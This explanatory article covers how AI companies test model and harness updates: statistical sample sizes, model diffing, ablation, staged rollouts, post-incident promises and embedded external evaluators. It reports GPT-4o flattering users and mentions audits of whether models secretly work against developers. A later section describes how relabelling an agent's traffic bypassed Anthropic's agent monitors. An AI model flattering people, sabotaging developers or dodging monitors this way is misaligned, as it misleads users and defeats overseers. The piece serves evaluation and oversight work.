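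### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the old version gets 80% of questions right and the new one 77%. If each version gets its own random set of questions, one set may happen to be easier, and this noise can hide the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,940 questions per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03²

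The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection.

If both versions answer the same questions, the company can compare them using only the flips. If 10% of answers flip, with losses on 6.5% of questions and gains on 3.5%, about 870 shared questions are enough to detect this three-point drop. They would produce about 87 flips on average, 57 of them losses and 30 gains. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split that uneven would come up only about once in 200 times. Detecting the same drop takes about 430 shared questions if 5% of answers flip, and about 1,740 if 20% do.

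Pairing would also have helped the pharmacy chain. If its two test runs are treated as independent, chance would produce a drop that large in the total score about 6% of the time. If the 500 answers included 30 losses and 14 gains, a paired test would lower that figure to about 2% without needing more questions.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) applies this method to successive revisions of a prompt. It labels each test item as recovered or regressed, and reports the total number of flips, or churn, alongside the net change in accuracy. A team that sees high churn but no net change knows to read the regressed items.

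Test results also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. In nearly all of the six model families, updates caused many more losses with a prompt built around a detailed rubric than with a simpler one. A company that tests an update only with its own prompts could underestimate the problems the update will cause for customers who use different prompts.

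Teams could save a lot of work by retesting only the answers likely to get worse, but Sheng and Lu found no signal that predicts these well for every type of task. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder maths and code. Combining signals rarely beat using the best single one.

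Running each question only once is also risky. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial with several Claude models, in which a database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a possible sign of silent changes to the infrastructure, but ordinary randomness in the model's output could explain it just as well. Only repeated runs on both days could have distinguished the two. The trial's more useful findings are that one model returned JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A score for correctness alone can easily miss such failures.

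Detecting rare behaviours takes much larger samples. If a model does something once in 1,000 replies, a tester who reads 20 replies has a 2% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 replies, and the tester still has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. Showing that the rate has doubled to two in 1,000 takes about 23,500 replies from each version. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent just one message a week, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies would still have appeared 500,000 times a week.

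### Looking for changes nobody predicted

Larger samples don't help if no question tests the behaviour that changed. One partial remedy is to test for past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests that covers a product's main uses and every failure its makers have already seen. The set runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document retrieval method changes, and after major updates to the documents. This should be good at catching known faults that return. It would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to put in the set.

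Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the discovery of new differences in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to two versions of a model. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, software grouped similar differences, and each group was summarised in a sentence. A judge model then checked the sentences on 500 new prompts.

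A comparison of a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview found changes that Google had not documented. The preview used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. A direct count of the tables and equations confirmed both increases. A program that reads Gemini's replies aloud or sends them as text messages could easily have trouble with that many tables.

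The method caught one of two planted changes. It found that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to recommend harmful things, even though the model did so on only 3.4% of the fresh prompts. It missed a model trained to assume that the user was a woman. Few of the prompts could have revealed that assumption, and the model showed it inconsistently even on those. A pharmacy that used everyday questions would have a similar problem if few of its customers' questions rested on a mistake. Kempf and colleagues write that such methods are not ready to serve as a safety audit by themselves.

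*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* reports a better result on planted changes. The researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, ran their method four times for each, and recovered the persona in all 144 runs. This is encouraging, but they had picked personas that show clearly in free text, and they counted a run as a success if any one of up to 35 proposed differences matched the persona. A team that didn't already know the answer would have to read the whole list and decide which differences mattered.

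The number of differences is also a poor measure of a change's size. On one set of prompts, the method confirmed more differences after a broad retraining (108) than after a narrow edit to a model's stored facts (41), as one would hope. On another set, it confirmed fewer after the retraining (25) than after the edit (37).

A company can also compare the internal activity of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a tool that learns a shared list of features, or recurring patterns of activity, for both models and picks out those that only one of them has. Kempf and colleagues think that access to internals could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about gender. The crosscoder paper, however, presents its method as a first step that other tests must follow up. The method is also of little use when a company edits a prompt or a default setting, because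 the model itself hasn't changed.

### Ten changes, 1,024 combinations

Anthropic's discovery that the word limits had hurt Claude Code is the best published evidence for line-by-line ablation, though it is only one case.

Ablation gets harder as changes accumulate. A release with ten changes has 45 possible pairs and 1,024 combinations, including the one with no changes. Testing each combination on 870 questions would take about 890,000 replies. That may be practical for changes to a prompt, but for changes to training, each combination could need its own training run.

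Teams can usually test only a few of the combinations, and the obvious ways to choose them miss different problems. Adding each change by itself to the old version takes ten tests, but it misses harm that needs two changes together, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Removing each change in turn from the complete release also takes ten tests, and it would reveal that kind of harm because removing either change stops it. But this method misses the effects of changes that duplicate each other. If a prompt has one instruction to be brief and another to use fewer than 50 words, removing either may change nothing, since the other still shortens the answer.

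Doing both means testing 22 versions, including the old one and the complete release. At 870 questions each, that is about 19,000 replies. Even this can fail to identify the cause if any two of three changes are enough to do the harm, because each is harmless alone and removing one leaves two that still do it.

Without ablation, a company can still learn that a release is worse overall by comparing it with the old version. Ablation is most useful for finding the cause, or for finding a harmful change that improvements elsewhere conceal. Anthropic shipped the word limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a comparison of the old and new products might well have shown an overall improvement and hidden the damage from that one line.

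### Testers, old conversations and code review

Expert testers gave the only warning before the GPT-4o update, so their record looks better than that of the formal tests. It is hard to know how much better, because OpenAI has published this one case in which testers were right, but not how often they have doubted versions that turned out to be fine. If that happens with every second release, letting any doubt block a launch would stop half of all releases unnecessarily.

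A less demanding way to use testers is to turn their doubts into measurements. "It feels slightly off" is hard to act on, but "it agrees with people too readily" suggests a test someone could write in a day. If the old version endorsed a bad plan 20% of the time and the new one 50%, about 40 bad plans per version would probably be enough to show the difference. According to the employees who spoke to the Times, some OpenAI staff apparently had a concern that specific.

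Replaying past conversations is another way to reach situations that test writers don't imagine. A company sends the users' messages from stored conversations to the new version and compares its replies with the old ones. Kempf and colleagues used a simple form of this with 1,000 real prompts. Longer conversations are harder to replay, because the stored text includes the old model's replies, and users would have written something else if they had received different ones. With a coding agent, the company must also restore the files and tools to their original state. Privacy rules limit which conversations staff can use.

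Replaying stored conversations would have caught the bug that erased Claude's reasoning only if the replay also reproduced the pauses between messages. The bug appeared after an hour without activity, so sending the messages one straight after another would never have triggered it. Engineers could simulate the pauses by faking the clock, but only if they thought to test for them. Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor Anthropic's April postmortem describes a replay, so the method could plausibly work, but there is hardly any public record of its use.

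There is slightly more evidence for automated code review. Opus 4.7 later found the reasoning bug that earlier reviews had missed, and Anthropic then gave its review tool access to additional repositories, because the model had needed them for context. But this was one bug, and the engineers who ran the test knew it was there. A fair test would include many changes, most of them harmless, and count the false alarms. Code review is also the wrong tool for an edit like the word limits, where the text was written as intended and the harm came from how the model responded to it.

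### Releasing a change slowly

A staged rollout gives a change to a small share of users first, and a soak period holds it there for a fixed time before the next stage. OpenAI gave the April 2025 update to all its users within two days, and could see two days later that something was wrong. If it had held the update at 5% of users for a week, about 25 million people would have had the flattering version instead of up to 500 million.

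It is less clear that OpenAI would have noticed the change during a slow rollout. It had already tried the update on a small group, who liked it. People began posting the model's absurd replies in public and complaining only after the full release. A slow rollout that relied on the same thumbs-up clicks would probably have led to the same decision a week later. OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as a sample of real replies scored for flattery.

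The length of the soak period also matters. Anthropic took 4 days to reverse the word limits, 15 days to fix the erased reasoning and 34 days to restore the default effort. A one-week soak would have been too short to catch the last two, at least at the speed Anthropic diagnosed them.

However, a staged rollout should also make diagnosis faster, because some users still have the old version on the same day. If Anthropic had chosen at random who received each of its three changes to Claude Code, it could have compared users with and without each one. Someone like Ben, who had both the lower effort and the erased reasoning in April, would have been in a known group with many others, and his experience would have been easier to interpret.

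### What the companies promised, and what followed

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if its measurements were rough and user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It planned to improve its evaluations and user trials, and to check more closely whether models follow its Model Spec. It wrote that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use would keep revealing problems.

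Anthropic made more specific promises in April 2026. It said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. It built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and told engineers to restrict an edit meant for one model to that model. It also said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, because an experiment on an internal version had helped hide the reasoning bug. Any change that "could trade off against intelligence" would get a soak period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

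That last condition can miss changes that nobody expects to affect quality. Anthropic intended the deletion of old reasoning to make idle sessions more efficient. If its engineers believed the deletion could not affect quality, the extra steps might not have applied to it. The rule for prompts is stronger because it covers every edit, regardless of its expected effect.

There are a few signs of how well OpenAI's reforms have worked. It used sycophancy scores in developing GPT-5, and the main model scored much better than GPT-4o. In June 2025 its monitoring caught a problem with o4-mini within a week, though any tests run before release had missed it. In January 2026 it accidentally shortened one of ChatGPT's thinking settings and took over three weeks to restore it. In October 2026 it was again updating a model to flatter people less, but it announced this as a routine adjustment, which suggests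 that the problem was milder or that OpenAI noticed it sooner.

It is too early to say much about Anthropic's new checks. Its September 2025 postmortem described evaluations that failed to reproduce what users were seeing, and the same thing happened in spring 2026, with different causes. Neither company seems to have published how many changes its new checks have stopped, which would be the most informative figure.

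### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, outside auditors mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for problems that arise earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI for short periods earlier in 2026, and both companies announced longer arrangements in the autumn.

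Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms. Six people have desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

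METR has disagreed with Anthropic in print. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, and METR had the right to disclose whether any redactions mattered to its conclusions.

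OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
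| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, unpaid |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it received. It has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

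The rules also bar Apollo from publishing information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce's own description supports his view.

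#### Do they look at routine updates?

So far, OpenAI's assessments apparently do not cover updates to products already in use. OpenAI writes that the first ones concern alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use", and none of the four subjects is such an update. Transluce's work comes closest, because it will review the scope of OpenAI's tests. A reviewer with that job in April 2025 might have pointed out that no launch test measured sycophancy.

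METR seems to have broad enough access at Anthropic to review a prompt edit, but its published work is about severe risks. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment period, 16 February to 16 March, included the day Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort. That change was unrelated to the assessment's subject, so METR had no reason to examine it.

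This is a sensible use of a few experts, since a model that sabotages its developers would be much worse than one that forgets why it edited a file. But it means the new auditors do not yet check the kind of change that caused most of the incidents. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the harness. All three of Claude Code's faults in 2026 were in the harness.

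There is some evidence that embedded auditors could find such faults if they looked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic bypassed them. METR considered some of the weaknesses it found "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

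Charnock and colleagues also consider when an audit should take place. A fixed-length review goes out of date as the company changes its systems. A review triggered by important changes would be more efficient, but the company has to notify the auditor. A company that considers its change minor will have no reason to do so, and those are the changes an auditor would most need to hear about. The paper therefore recommends a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reports would still have come too late for the users in most of these incidents, which were over within five weeks, but a continuously present auditor could raise a concern on the day.

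Permanent inspectors don't guarantee that a review will catch a change in behaviour either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every plant, but its inspectors accepted Edison's evaluation of the new steam generators at San Onofre.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given. METR discloses the ties. Anthropic's power to withdraw that authority seems the strongest objection, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR's partial disagreement over the July models suggests that the ties have not silenced it, though a dispute about a threshold is a fairly mild test of independence.

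Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### When a fix cannot wait

All of these procedures take time, and delay can hurt people too. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery was itself a quick edit to the system prompt, made the night before the company began the slower rollback. If OpenAI had required weeks of testing before making that edit, hundreds of millions of people would have been using the flattering version for longer.

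Heavy review can also make releases riskier. If approval takes a month, teams will save up their changes and release them together. A company that used to ship ten changes separately, with a comparison after each, would then ship all ten at once, though there are 1,024 possible combinations of including or leaving out each change. OpenAI was already combining many adjustments in each update to GPT-4o.

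An urgent edit can also do harm. In the *FIGS* tests, a prompt that asked models to put accuracy first reduced flattery but made them withhold support more often from people who deserved it. OpenAI's emergency instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" may have had a similar side effect, which would have mattered because so many people use ChatGPT for personal advice. Even so, the instruction was very likely better than leaving the model unchanged for another day.

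The usual compromise is to release an urgent fix first and review it fully afterwards. Returning to the previous version is normally the safest fix because the company already knows how that version behaves, although the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. A newly written fix should get at least a short paired test before release. A large company could probably send 870 questions to two versions and score the 1,740 replies within an hour or two. The ablations, the long sessions with expert testers and the soak period can wait until the fix is live.

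The second review of an emergency change may never happen, because people turn to other work once the emergency is over. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround to Claude's serving software that hid a deeper bug until engineers removed the workaround eight months later. A proper review in January might have found the bug while the workaround was still protecting users.

A deadline for reviewing emergency changes would help. The company could allow two weeks for each change, after which someone must either show a completed review or explain the delay to a senior person outside the team. Automatically removing the change at the deadline would be a mistake, since that could bring back the original harm. Managers would also need to limit who can declare an emergency, or a team with a late product will soon declare one without good reason. The list of emergency releases should be short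 enough for an embedded auditor to read in full every quarter and count how many got their second review.
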